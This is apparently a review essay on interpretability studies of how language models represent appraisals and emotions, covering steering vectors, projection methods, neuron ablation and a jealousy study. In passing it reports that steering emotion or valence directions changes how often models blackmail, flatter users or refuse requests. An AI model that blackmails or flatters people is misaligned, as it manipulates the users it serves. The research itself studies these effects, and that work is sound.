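$$\text{corr}(a,e) = \frac{\mathbf{v}_a^{\top}\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{w}_e}{\sqrt{\mathbf{v}_a^{\top}\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{v}_a}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_e^{\top}\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{w}_e}},$$

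where $\mathbf{C}$ records how the numbers in the hidden state vary together across texts. It is guaranteed to equal the cosine similarity only if all the numbers vary independently and by the same amount, which is unlikely in a language model. Plotting this correlation by layer would be a better test of whether appraisals and emotions separate.

A direction that is almost orthogonal to an emotion vector can also affect which emotion the model outputs. *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same model and data as Tak and colleagues to test directions built from simple concepts such as "do" and "bad". These directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 to the emotion vectors, but adding them at layer 11 substantially raised the scores of the intended emotions, presumably because later layers process the added vector further.

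The fading may occur because the last layers help choose the next word, so the emotion vector could increasingly point towards the emotion word itself. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, found that emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B begin to point towards their own words halfway through the network. In the 2B and 9B versions, however, the typical vector did so from the first layer. It is therefore unclear whether this explains the fading in Llama.

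### Whether valence and arousal are enough

Pleasantness, one of the two appraisals that Tak and colleagues plotted, is very close to valence, so it could align with emotions in any model that separates good feelings from bad. A simpler explanation would be that the model arranges emotions by valence and arousal, and that appraisals add nothing beyond those two.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for the valence and arousal scales in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They took texts labelled with exactly one of 27 emotions, averaged the last token's hidden state for each emotion, and subtracted the average for neutral texts. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the resulting vectors differ most. They also prompted each model to rate the valence and arousal of the 27 emotion words, and fitted weighted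 combinations of the components to these ratings.

In Llama, the first component alone correlated with the valence ratings at up to 0.89, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. Weighted combinations of components reached 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Weighting several components freely makes it easy to fit 27 ratings closely, so these two figures are less impressive than they look.

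Sun and colleagues ran a more demanding test, comparing the model's activations for 44,728 English words with human ratings. Activations along the valence direction correlated with the valence ratings at 0.71. For arousal the correlation was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on a situation, which an isolated word does not supply. In longer texts, adding the arousal direction did make the model's answers to neutral prompts higher in arousal, as scored by a separate program, with little change in valence.

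Hollowell found a clearer arousal axis in Gemma. He compared the two leading components of his 171 emotion vectors with human ratings, which were available for 45 of the emotions. The first component correlated with valence at 0.72 and the second with arousal at 0.67, close to the 0.81 and 0.66 that Anthropic reported for Claude. However, he did not count arousal as replicated, because it lined up with the second component only from layer 27 onwards and only with the full set of emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation with arousal dropped to 0.43, which largely explains why Sun and colleagues found no single arousal component.

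His follow-up covered six Gemma 2 models, a base and an assistant-trained version at each of three sizes. Correlations for valence ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 across the six models, and those for arousal from 0.36 to 0.67. Valence is therefore well supported as the main axis, at least for emotions as Claude portrays them in fiction. The arousal correlation depends much more on the model, the layer and the choice of emotions.

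In Gemma 2 27B, the first two components account for 26.7 and 13.4 per cent of the variation among emotion vectors, which leaves about 60 per cent for other dimensions. The third component, at 11.6 per cent, is nearly as large as the second. Hollowell proposes testing whether it corresponds to dominance, a third psychological scale that measures how much in control a person feels. Sun and colleagues also leave dominance to future work. Dominance is close to the appraisal of power, which Ellsworth and Scherer expect to separate anger from fear, so finding a dominance axis would give some support to appraisal theory.

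The second component may mix arousal with something like power. "Playful", "outraged" and "indignant" are at its activated end. "Terrified" and "hysterical" describe states at least as agitated, but Hollowell lists them at the negative end of the valence component instead. Power could explain the difference, since an outraged person is usually ready to confront someone and a terrified person is not. This interpretation is speculative, and testing it would require ratings of power for the same emotions.

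Neither Hollowell nor Sun and colleagues measured appraisals, so their results cannot show how much appraisals would add. *Semantic Primes as Explanans* provides the closest evidence. It reports that valence dominates the arrangement of emotions in Llama 3.2 1B and that the contrast between one's own agency and another's is secondary. Smith and Ellsworth found a similar order in people in 1985.

### Semantic primes as an alternative

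*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* proposes replacing appraisals with more basic components from the Natural Semantic Metalanguage of the linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard. They hold that about 65 concepts, including "I", "someone", "do", "want" and "bad", cannot be defined in simpler terms, and that combinations of these can define everything else. In these terms, guilt is roughly "I did something bad; I feel bad because of this." Replacing the first "I" with "someone" gives something like anger.

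The philosophical part of the argument for primes is that explaining guilt by unpleasantness explains one feeling by another, whereas an explanation in primes ends in concepts that need no further analysis. This objection has some force against pleasantness but much less against agency or predictability, which are not feelings. The definition of guilt in primes also contains "feel bad", which is about as emotional as "unpleasant".

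To find prime directions, the author generated 11,902 pairs of sentences that differ in one prime, such as "The nurse wants to play the piano" and "The nurse played the piano". Linear probes could read at least 30 of the 32 primes tested in each of four models. The author then added various directions to the hidden state of Llama 3.2 1B at layer 11 and measured how much the score of the intended emotion rose, averaged over guilt, anger, joy and sadness:

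| Direction added | Average rise in score |
|---|---|
| Emotion vector | 9.80 |
| Combination of primes | 3.73 |
| Best single prime | 3.62 |
| Combination of appraisals | 2.11 |
| Most closely associated appraisal | 1.29 |
| Random-concept control | 0.02 |

Prime directions clearly had more effect than appraisal directions here, but the difference could be due to the training data as well as the choice of concepts. The prime directions came from tightly controlled sentence pairs, while the appraisal directions came from people's ratings of real events, which are noisy and entangled with the emotion labels. Cleaner training data might have improved the appraisal directions.

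The results also give little support to the idea that the model builds emotions by combining primes. A single prime had almost the same effect as the full combination. A classifier given only each hidden state's position along the 32 prime directions identified the emotion with an accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for 32 random directions. Weighted sums of the relevant primes matched the emotion vectors little better than chance, and adding such a sum in Gemma 2 9B had no effect.

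The author suggests that the middle layers combine primes in a non-linear way, leaving little trace of them afterwards. Of the 18 primes tested, only "feel" and "someone" were still readable at the answer position. This explanation is possible, but the author calls it a sketch and has not identified the computation.

The vocabularies of primes and appraisals may also differ less than the paper implies. "I did something bad" expresses self-agency and an unwelcome event, and "someone did something bad" expresses other-agency. Primes had their largest advantage over appraisals on this contrast. The experiment may therefore have found a better way to measure agency rather than an alternative to it.

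### Results that would favour each description

Valence and arousal would be enough to describe the emotion vectors if, after researchers removed those two directions, what remained varied from one model or collection of texts to another. If fear and anger still differed in the same way across models, more dimensions would be needed.

The case for appraisals would be stronger if ratings of agency and control predicted where emotions lie in what remained, including emotions left out of the fit. Crowd-enVENT can't test this well because it has 21 appraisals and only 13 emotion labels, so some weighting of the appraisals would probably fit almost any arrangement of the emotions perfectly. Researchers would need to choose two or three appraisals in advance, or collect ratings for many more emotions, such as the 171 in Hollowell's study.

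To support primes, experiments would have to show that a full combination moves the model towards the right emotion more reliably than the best single prime in it, including in models larger than Llama 3.2 1B. The combination would also have to outperform appraisal directions trained on sentence pairs of the same quality, such as "I forgot to file the application" and "A colleague forgot to file the application".

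## Steering appraisals to change the inferred emotion

Suppose a model answers "guilt" for an account of a failed project. If it uses agency to infer emotions, adding a vector that raises other-agency in its hidden state should move the answer towards "anger", even though the text stays the same. Tak and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.2 1B with three appraisals: pleasantness, other-agency and predictability. In the middle layers, the answers mostly moved as appraisal theory predicts. However, the added vector may already have contained some of the emotion, so it is hard to tell whether the model inferred the new emotion from the changed appraisal.

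### Isolating one appraisal

Appraisal vectors overlap because the ratings used to derive them are correlated. People who describe being wronged tend to rate the event as both unpleasant and caused by someone else, so a probe for other-agency will partly respond to unpleasantness. Adding the probe's vector to the hidden state would change both appraisals, and a rise in inferred anger could come from either.

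Tak and colleagues therefore remove from each appraisal vector the part that it shares with the others. With the other appraisal vectors as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{A}$, the calculation is

$$\mathbf{z}_a = \mathbf{v}_a - \mathbf{A}\mathbf{c}, \qquad \mathbf{c} = (\mathbf{A}^{\top}\mathbf{A})^{-1}\mathbf{A}^{\top}\mathbf{v}_a.$$

The weights in $\mathbf{c}$ bring $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{c}$, a weighted sum of the other appraisal vectors, as close as possible to $\mathbf{v}_a$. Subtracting that sum leaves $\mathbf{z}_a$, which they call the unique effect vector. They scale it to length 1 and add it to the activation with a strength $\beta$:

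$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \beta\,\frac{\mathbf{z}_a}{\|\mathbf{z}_a\|}.$$

A positive $\beta$ raises the appraisal and a negative one lowers it. Because $\mathbf{z}_a$ is orthogonal to every column of $\mathbf{A}$, steering does not change the estimates from the other appraisal probes at that layer. The estimate for $a$ changes by $\beta\|\mathbf{z}_a\|$, so if the subtraction leaves little of the original vector, a given $\beta$ changes the appraisal only slightly.

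To change several appraisals at once, Tak and colleagues add the vectors for the appraisals they want to raise and subtract the vectors for those they want to lower. They then remove from the result any component along the vectors for appraisals they want to keep fixed.

### An example in two dimensions

For example, in a hidden state with only two numbers, the pleasantness vector might be (1, 0) and the raw other-agency vector (0.8, 0.6), so the two overlap heavily. The part of the other-agency vector that lies along pleasantness is (0.8, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.6), and scaling that to length 1 gives (0, 1).

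Let the weights for anger be (−1, 1) and those for guilt (−1, −1). Both emotions are unpleasant, and they differ only in agency. A text with the hidden state (−1, −0.2) scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for anger and 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 for guilt, so the model outputs "guilt". Adding 0.5 of the cleaned vector moves the state to (−1, 0.3), which changes agency but not pleasantness. Anger now scores 1.3 and guilt 0.7, so the output becomes "anger".

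Adding 0.5 of the raw vector would have moved the state to (−0.6, 0.1). Anger would still have scored highest, by 0.7 to 0.5, but pleasantness would have risen by 0.4. At higher strengths, this rise in pleasantness can change the inferred emotion. If the model also has a joy vector of (1, 0), adding twice the raw vector gives (0.6, 1), which scores 0.6 for joy and 0.4 for anger, so an experimenter trying to produce anger would get joy. Adding twice the cleaned vector gives (−1, 1.8), which scores 2.8 for anger and −1 for joy.

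### What happened at layer 9

Tak and colleagues applied the method to the texts that Llama 3.2 1B had labelled correctly, and compared how often it gave each of the 13 labels before and after steering. Layer 9 gave the clearest results. Raising pleasantness there increased the share of joy and pride labels, while lowering it increased sadness, guilt and anger. Raising other-agency increased anger, and lowering it increased guilt. Changing predictability also shifted the labels in a way that they consider theoretically plausible. All these shifts grew with the strength of the steering.

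Combining pleasantness with other-agency is a harder test, because the model has to separate emotions that are equally pleasant or unpleasant:

| | Other-agency raised | Other-agency lowered |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleasantness raised** | More joy | More pride, no joy |
| **Pleasantness lowered** | More anger | More guilt and fear, no anger |

The paper's appendix shows that pride replaced joy when Tak and colleagues lowered other-agency in layers 9 to 11. Appraisal theory would also predict this, since people usually feel proud of things they have done themselves. The main text reports pride without joy as a result of combining the two appraisals, which could be misread as raising both.

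The bottom right cell fits the theory less well. Anger disappeared, as expected when nobody else is to blame. But in the human ratings, fear has slightly higher other-agency than sadness (2.9 against 2.8), so it is not obvious why lowering other-agency would increase fear.

Tak and colleagues also steered pleasantness and predictability together. Making events seem less predictable turned pride into surprise, presumably when they also raised pleasantness, and produced more fear than anger, presumably when they lowered pleasantness. The fear result is some of the better evidence in the study, because changing pleasantness alone would not have separated fear from anger. In the human ratings, the two are almost equally unpleasant, but fearful events are less predictable (2.2 against 2.8).

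### Which appraisals stayed fixed

The interpretation of each of these results depends on which appraisals Tak and colleagues held fixed. The formula in their main text removes all the other appraisal vectors, while the more general version in their appendix leaves the choice open. They don't list which ones they held fixed in each experiment, and they mention selecting a subset of the 21 dimensions for their analyses.

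The choice matters most for pleasantness, because crowd-enVENT has separate ratings for pleasantness and unpleasantness. The two are nearly opposites, so their vectors should point in nearly opposite directions. Removing the unpleasantness direction from the pleasantness vector would then leave almost nothing.

In the two-dimensional example, let the unpleasantness vector be (−0.98, 0.2). Projecting it out of the pleasantness vector (1, 0) leaves about (0.04, 0.2), which is a fifth of the original length. Scaling this back to length 1 gives about (0.2, 0.98). The experimenter would call this vector "pleasantness", but adding it would mostly change the second number, which in this example separates anger from guilt. In a real model, the remainder could also be mostly noise from training the probes, which the scaling would magnify.

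Leaving out unpleasantness might not be enough, because expected positive consequences overlap with pleasantness almost as much. Raising pleasantness did increase joy and pride, which suggests that Tak and colleagues held neither unpleasantness nor expected positive consequences fixed, or that the probes differed enough to leave a useful part of the pleasantness vector after the subtraction. Reporting the length of each vector before and after the subtraction would settle this.

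Lowering other-agency, the appraisal that other people caused the event, produced guilt. If other people did not cause an event, the person might have caused it, which suggests guilt, or something like a storm might have, which suggests sadness. If self-agency was free to vary, the steering may have raised it too, which would easily explain the guilt. If Tak and colleagues held self-agency fixed, nothing in the changed appraisals implies that the person is to blame, and the result might reflect only that guilty people rate other-agency lower than sad people do (2.4 against 2.8).

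### Early and late layers

Steering did not work as intended outside the middle of the network. In the early layers, strong steering changed the answers, but often in the wrong direction. For example, raising pleasantness reduced joy and pride. In the late layers, the answers changed much less.

Tak and colleagues give two explanations for the early failures. The first, that the middle layers overwrite whatever the experimenter adds, would account for pushes that do nothing but not for pushes that reduce joy. The second, which fits better, is that the early layers don't yet represent appraisals linearly, so the early vectors probably pointed towards something else.

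They attribute the failures in the last layers to the near-zero cosine similarity between appraisal and emotion vectors there. This can only be part of the reason, because later layers can convert an appraisal vector into an emotion even if it is nearly orthogonal to the emotion vectors, although few layers remain to do so near the end of the network.

Tak and colleagues also added emotion vectors directly. This was also ineffective in the early layers but much more successful after layer 9, especially when the vectors were added strongly. In the late layers, adding the anger vector changes the answer, while adding the other-agency vector does little. This may be because the model turns appraisals into emotions around layers 10 and 11, so changing an appraisal later has no effect on the emotion. But the same pattern would appear if the appraisal vectors still overlapped with the emotion vectors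 at layer 9 but not in later layers.

### Pushing the emotion directly

The second explanation is a serious objection to treating these results as evidence for appraisals. Adding the cleaned vector $\mathbf{z}_a$ at some layer changes the emotion probe's score for emotion $e$ at that layer by

$$\Delta \hat{y}_e = \beta\,\frac{\mathbf{w}_e^{\top}\mathbf{z}_a}{\|\mathbf{z}_a\|},$$

where $\mathbf{w}_e$ is the emotion vector. If the two vectors overlap, the score changes immediately, before the model has computed anything further. That is what happened in the two-dimensional example: the cleaned vector raised the anger score by 0.5 and lowered the guilt score by 0.5 through the overlap alone. The cleaning removes the other appraisals but leaves in any part of an emotion vector that those appraisals do not share.

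In the semantic-primes experiment on the same model, adding the most closely associated appraisal vector raised the intended emotion's score about 13 per cent as much as adding the emotion vector did. If the two added vectors were equally long and their effects were roughly proportional to their components along the emotion vector, a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 between them would be enough to explain the appraisal vector's effect.

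An experimenter can also change the emotion in a model's output without using an appraisal vector. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traces the expression of emotions to particular neurons and attention units, tests them by switching them off or strengthening them, and combines them into circuits that control the emotion of the generated text. The study is about writing emotionally, which is a different task from naming a described person's emotion.

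Steering could affect the model's answer even more directly. Sun, Yan and colleagues found that their valence and arousal directions also changed how often models refused requests or flattered users. They propose that steering makes some words more likely and that the other changes in behaviour follow from this. In the experiment of Tak and colleagues, raising pleasantness might favour "joy" and "pride" simply because they are pleasant words. Researchers could check this by asking the model to answer with arbitrary letters, with "A" standing for joy in one prompt and anger in another. Making pleasant words more likely would then no longer favour the right answer.

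Researchers can test whether the steering effect comes from overlap with the emotion vectors by adding all 13 of them to the matrix of vectors to remove, alongside the other appraisals. What remains of the other-agency vector is at right angles to every emotion vector, so adding it doesn't change any of the emotion probe's scores at that layer. If the model still answers "anger" more often, the change must come from how later layers process the added vector. This test is impossible in the two-dimensional example because the anger and guilt vectors span the whole plane, so removing them leaves nothing to add. It is possible in a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, where removing 13 emotions and 20 appraisals eliminates at most 33 dimensions.

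Tak and colleagues do not report this control. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) uses the same projection to steer two causes of jealousy in eight models. It removes the other cause and a placebo factor from each cause's vector, but does not remove the jealousy vector.

There is some reason to expect the effect would survive. The prime directions worked even though they were nearly orthogonal to the emotion vectors, so later layers in Llama 3.2 1B can turn something other than an emotion vector into an emotion. No one has shown that these layers do the same with appraisals.

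Neither outcome of the control would be conclusive. If the steering effect persisted, it might come from a second direction for anger that remained after the first was removed, since hidden states contain redundant information. Researchers could reduce this risk by training a new emotion probe on what is left, removing its vectors too, and repeating until no linear probe can identify the emotion. If the effect disappeared, the original steering might have acted on anger directly. The appraisal might also be part of the emotion, as some psychologists believe it is in people, in which case removing anger necessarily removes some of the other-agency.

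### What steering can establish about causes

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against using decodability (an association between activations and a concept) to justify claims about control (the effect of an intervention). Tak and colleagues have evidence of both, but neither shows that the model uses the direction when it answers "guilt" for an unaltered text.

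Removing the direction would be a more relevant test than adding to it. If the model ordinarily relies on other-agency to separate anger from guilt, setting every text to the same average other-agency at layer 9 should make it confuse the two, while leaving its inferences of joy and sadness mostly unchanged. Doing the same with a random direction of the same length should not have this effect. The test would also show how much the model depends on the appraisal. Adding a large amount of the direction cannot show this, because it may move the hidden state further than any real text would.

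Tak and colleagues measured only the emotion label, which leaves open whether the direction has the other effects an appraisal should have. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that interventions on emotion vectors, which change how often models engage in blackmail or flattery, demonstrate only a weak kind of use. A stronger demonstration would include coordinated changes in appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act. A comparable test for other-agency would ask several questions about the same event. After steering, the model should also blame the colleague for the failed project and expect the woman to confront him instead of apologising.

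They describe their results as strong evidence that the middle layers contribute directly to cognitive processes related to emotion, but in their limitations section they leave open whether appraisals cause the emotions, follow from them or merely accompany them. This caution is justified. The experiment shows that pushing along an appraisal vector in the middle of a small model can change the inferred emotion in specific and mostly sensible ways, but pushing directly on the emotion could produce many of the same changes.

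### Disabling neurons in RoBERTa

Li, Su and colleagues had earlier intervened on appraisal-related activations by switching off neurons, the individual units in a model's feed-forward layers. Their 2023 paper, *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, studied RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. They had it decide whether Reddit comments expressed each of 27 emotions. For each emotion, they trained a separate prompt of 100 artificial tokens and left the model itself unchanged. Average accuracy ranged from 68 per cent for realization to 96 per cent for gratitude.

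They also collected human ratings of the 27 emotions on 14 attributes. Two were valence and arousal, and six measured how well an emotion matched a typical facial expression. The other six were appraisals: control, fairness, self-related, other-related, expectedness and non-novelty. They derived these appraisals from 299 people's answers to 38 questions about an event each person remembered.

To find the neurons related to an attribute, Li and colleagues ranked all 36,864 neurons by how closely their responses followed the attribute's ratings. If grief and remorse have similar ratings for control, for instance, a control neuron should respond similarly to the prompts for both. The researchers then set the top-ranked neurons for each attribute to zero, between 1,500 and 6,000 at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

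Twelve of the 14 attributes had a significant effect, including control, fairness and expectedness. The exceptions were the disgusted face and the self-related appraisal. The effects were largest at 4,000 neurons, about a ninth of the total. Attributes that mattered more when people judged the similarity of two emotions also tended to matter more in the model, with an average correlation of 0.47.

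The study covers more appraisals than the later steering experiments, but its evidence about each is weaker. Li and colleagues chose neurons by their responses to the 27 emotion prompts, which contained no events. A neuron that tracks the control ratings of emotions necessarily helps distinguish those emotions, so disabling it should do more harm than disabling a random neuron, even if the model has no representation of control. A stricter comparison would use neurons that distinguish the emotions equally well but do not track any of the 14 attributes.

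The damage also did not appear to be specific to particular emotions, although appraisal theory suggests that disabling fairness neurons should impair the recognition of anger more than that of amusement. Li and colleagues tested whether the 27 emotions fell into distinct groups according to how much each attribute mattered, and found no evidence that they did. They tested only for separate clusters, however, and could have missed a gradual difference between emotions. Steering has the advantage of changing an appraisal in a known direction, so researchers can check whether the answer moves towards the right emotion.

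### Steering valence, arousal and dominance

More recent studies have steered broad affective scales, most often valence, and measured a model's behaviour instead of the emotion it infers. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) built positive and negative directions from short passages about states such as relief, serenity, dread and weariness, and added them in the middle layer of several open-weight models. It limited the steering strength so that the generated text stayed coherent, and also prepared mutually orthogonal random vectors. Both precautions would be useful in appraisal steering too.

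In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered valence, arousal and dominance. They define dominance as the sense of control that accompanies an emotional state, which makes it the closest of the three to an appraisal. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B at layer 17 and repeated the experiments with gpt-oss-20B at layer 11.

They used pairs of prompts that gave the model the same task but assigned it different emotional labels. For each scale, they took the 50 sparse-autoencoder features that differed most between paired prompts and kept those that differed consistently. They then converted these features into a direction, scaled it to the size of the hidden state, and added it to that state while the model worked.

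Steering dominance had some of the largest effects. On multi-step agent tasks, moderately high dominance raised the model's overall success rate by 28 per cent compared with the neutral setting. High dominance also reduced unsafe answers by 68 per cent on average, though this may be partly because the model often gave a generic refusal at that setting. In a control experiment on a logic test, steering randomly chosen features produced 71 per cent less variation in performance than steering the selected ones, so the selected features do have a distinctive effect.

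It is less certain that the dominance features represent control. To check the direction, Sun, Li and colleagues had the model write stories at different dominance settings and scored them with a separate program. The scores correlated at 0.92 with the intended dominance. But on the program's test texts, its dominance scores correlated at only 0.51 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.85 for valence. The program could have been responding to something else that changes with the steering, such as a positive tone. Sun, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the three scales are not strictly independent, and unlike Tak and colleagues, they did not remove the part the directions share.

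Even an accurate dominance direction would differ from controllability, because dominance is part of an emotional state, while controllability is a judgement about an event. For example, a frightened passenger feels powerless (low dominance) because she judges that she can do nothing about the turbulence (low controllability). The experiment also changed how the model performed its own tasks. It did not change how much control the model attributed to someone in a story, or test whether less control turned anger into fear.

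### The dimensions that remain untested

Of the five dimensions that most appraisal theorists accept, only agency has clear steering results for emotion inference, and those are for other-agency in one small model. Crowd-enVENT has ratings for goal relevance, goal congruence and control, so researchers could steer these dimensions with Tak and colleagues' method. *CAREBench* (2026) varies relevance and congruence by changing the wording of the texts, not the activations.

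Steering controllability would be especially informative because it should separate fear from anger. Certainty is harder to study because doing so requires new texts in which people differ in how sure they are.

In the table, "no separate result" means that the dataset includes a rating for the dimension, but Tak and colleagues describe no finding specific to it.

| Dimension | Read from activations | Changed in activations |
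|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | Llama 3.2 1B: Tak and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, inferred emotion: Tak and colleagues |
| Other-agency | Llama 3.2 1B: Tak and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, inferred emotion: Tak and colleagues |
| Predictability | Llama 3.2 1B: Tak and colleagues; RoBERTa, as expectedness: Li and colleagues | Steered in Llama 3.2 1B: Tak and colleagues; neurons disabled in RoBERTa: Li and colleagues |
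| Self-agency | No separate result | **Gap**; only indirect evidence from lowering other-agency |
| Goal relevance | No separate result | **Gap** |
| Goal congruence | No separate result | **Gap** |
| Controllability | RoBERTa, as control: Li and colleagues | **Gap** for steering; neurons disabled in RoBERTa: Li and colleagues |
| Certainty | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| Fairness | RoBERTa: Li and colleagues | Neurons disabled in RoBERTa: Li and colleagues |
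| A rival's superiority and relevance to self-image | Eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models: Shou and Guan | The same models, jealousy judgements: Shou and Guan |
| Valence | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and 14B: Sun, Yan and colleagues; Gemma 2: Hollowell | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and 14B: Sun, Yan and colleagues; Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B: Sun, Li and colleagues; other open-weight models: *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* |
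| Arousal | The same models as valence, less reliably | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and 14B: Sun, Yan and colleagues; Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B: Sun, Li and colleagues |
| Dominance | Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B: Sun, Li and colleagues | The same models, task behaviour only: Sun, Li and colleagues |

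## Jealousy as a combination of two appraisals

In an April 2026 preprint, Shou and Guan steered appraisals for only one emotion, but did so in eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They studied social-comparison jealousy, the pain of seeing someone else do better, which many psychologists would call envy. They propose that models build it from two judgements: superiority (whether the other person has done better) and relevance (whether the domain matters to the jealous person's identity).

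They conclude that the models represent jealousy as a linear combination of the two appraisals. Their steering results are good evidence that both appraisal directions affect jealousy ratings, but much weaker evidence that the effects add up.

### Relevance to identity

Relevance to a person's identity is a special form of goal relevance. Tracy and Robins (2004), in *Putting the Self Into Self-Conscious Emotions*, distinguish events that matter for survival and reproduction from events that matter for who a person is or wants to be. A man who meets a bear while camping fears it because it threatens his survival. If his girlfriend is with him and he sees himself as her protector, the bear also matters to his identity, and he may feel pride if he scares it away or shame if he runs. Tracy and Robins hold that people feel pride, shame or guilt only about events they judge relevant to their identity,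 and they warn that appraisal theories sometimes conflate this judgement with general goal relevance.

Shou and Guan's materials do not separate relevance to goals from relevance to identity either. In one of their vignettes, you have dreamed for four years of becoming your college baseball team's ace pitcher, while in its counterpart you joined the team only for course credits. The two players differ in both what they want and how they see themselves. A cleaner contrast would include a player who has no interest in baseball but needs the starting place to keep a scholarship, so that the place matters a great deal to her goals but little to her identity.

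### From sentence pairs to a jealousy score

For each concept, Shou and Guan assembled 200 pairs of short scenarios with closely matched wording. In one pair for superiority, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show. The next performer sounds like a professional in one version and forgets the words in the other. The prompt asks the model whether the other person's advantage is high or low, and Shou and Guan record the hidden state at the last token, just before the answer. The concept's vector is the average difference within pairs:

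$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{high}} - \mathbf{x}_i^{\text{low}}\right).$$

If one pair differs by (2, 1) and another by (2, −1), the average is (2, 0). The second number varied by accident and cancels out. Anything that differs in the same way across most pairs stays in the vector, whether or not it belongs to the concept.

A second dataset combines the concepts in longer vignettes. Each one describes how much the domain matters to you, the weekday, your failure, and then what happened to someone else. In the high-jealousy baseball vignette, the coach leaves you on the bench one Tuesday and names your teammate Mike as the ace pitcher. In the low-jealousy version, it is Thursday and all the reserves, including Mike, stay on the bench.

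The weekday is a placebo because it should not affect jealousy. Shou and Guan extract a weekday vector in the same way as the others, then use the projection method of Tak and colleagues to remove from each factor's vector whatever it shares with the other two.

### Results in eight models

Shou and Guan tested the vectors by training them on four fifths of the pairs and checking whether the "high" scenario lay further along the vector than the "low" one in the remaining fifth. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy fluctuated in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle ones and then stabilised near 100 per cent. The test is easier than it sounds, because the vector only has to rank two almost identical texts, and Shou and Guan had already discarded pairs that the model misjudged. Some concepts also had high accuracy in very early layers, but those vectors worked poorly in later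 layers. Shou and Guan suspect that they had picked up superficial cues such as sentence length.

They then measured how far each vignette's hidden state lies along the vectors for jealousy, superiority, relevance and weekday. At each of the middle-to-late layers they fitted

$$\tilde{s}_{\text{jealousy}} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_S\,\tilde{s}_{\text{superiority}} + \beta_R\,\tilde{s}_{\text{relevance}} + \beta_W\,\tilde{s}_{\text{weekday}},$$

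where each $\tilde{s}$ is a position along a vector, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights $\beta$ are therefore comparable. Superiority and relevance had strong positive weights in all eight models, and the weekday's weight stayed near zero. Relevance gained weight relative to superiority with depth, and by the last layers it had overtaken superiority or nearly done so. The fit was good in the later layers of every model.

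In the steering experiments, Shou and Guan had the models rate jealousy from 1 to 5. They added the superiority or relevance vector to the hidden state for low-jealousy vignettes and subtracted it for high-jealousy ones. Both interventions moved the ratings in the intended direction, most reliably in the middle-to-late layers, while the weekday vector had little effect. In Gemma-3-12B, the effects were strongest at layer 23. Superiority was slightly better at lowering jealousy and relevance slightly better at raising it.

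In Gemma-3-12B they also removed each direction instead of adding to it, setting the hidden state's position along the vector to zero:

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{z})\,\mathbf{z},$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the cleaned vector, scaled to length 1. The jealousy rating clearly fell, which suggests that the model ordinarily relies on the direction, although zero may not be a neutral value. If vignettes with a superior rival have a position of about 40 and the others about 30, setting both to zero pushes them far below anything the model normally computes. Setting them all to the average of 35 would remove the difference without that side effect. Shou and Guan did not make removal part of their main method because other models, such as Llama, may compensate for a missing direction in later layers. The evidence from removal therefore comes from one model.

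### Does jealousy add up?

Shou and Guan interpret superiority as a switch that turns jealousy on and relevance as a variable resistor that sets its strength. Adjusting the resistor does nothing while the switch is off, so in this analogy the effect of relevance depends on superiority, which statisticians call an interaction. If the combination were purely additive, making the domain more relevant would raise jealousy by the same amount whether or not the rival had done better.

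The reference scores in the vignette dataset contain such an interaction. Shou and Guan assign a jealousy of 5 when both factors are present, 2 for superiority alone, and 1 in the other two cases. With $S$ and $R$ equal to 1 when a factor is present and 0 when it is absent, the exact formula is

$$J = 1 + S + 3SR.$$

Relevance appears only in the product, so it has no effect without a superior rival. If the four combinations are equally common, the best formula without a product is

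$$\hat{J} = 0.25 + 2.5S + 1.5R.$$

| Rival superior | Domain relevant | Reference score | Additive estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 | 4.25 | 0.75 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 2.75 | −0.75 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| No | No | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The reference scores average 2.25, and their squared deviations from that average sum to 10.75. The squared errors of the additive formula sum to 2.25, so

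$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{2.25}{10.75} \approx 0.79.$$

An additive formula therefore explains about 79 per cent of the variance in scores that are not additive, so a high $R^2$ cannot establish that two factors simply add up. The formula predicts that relevance alone raises jealousy by 1.5 points, when the true figure is zero.

This calculation applies to the four reference scores. Shou and Guan's regression uses positions along vectors, so its $R^2$ could be higher or lower than 0.79 for other reasons. For example, if the hidden state moves along the relevance vector mainly when the rival is also superior, the "relevance" measurement would already include the interaction, and an additive regression could fit almost perfectly.

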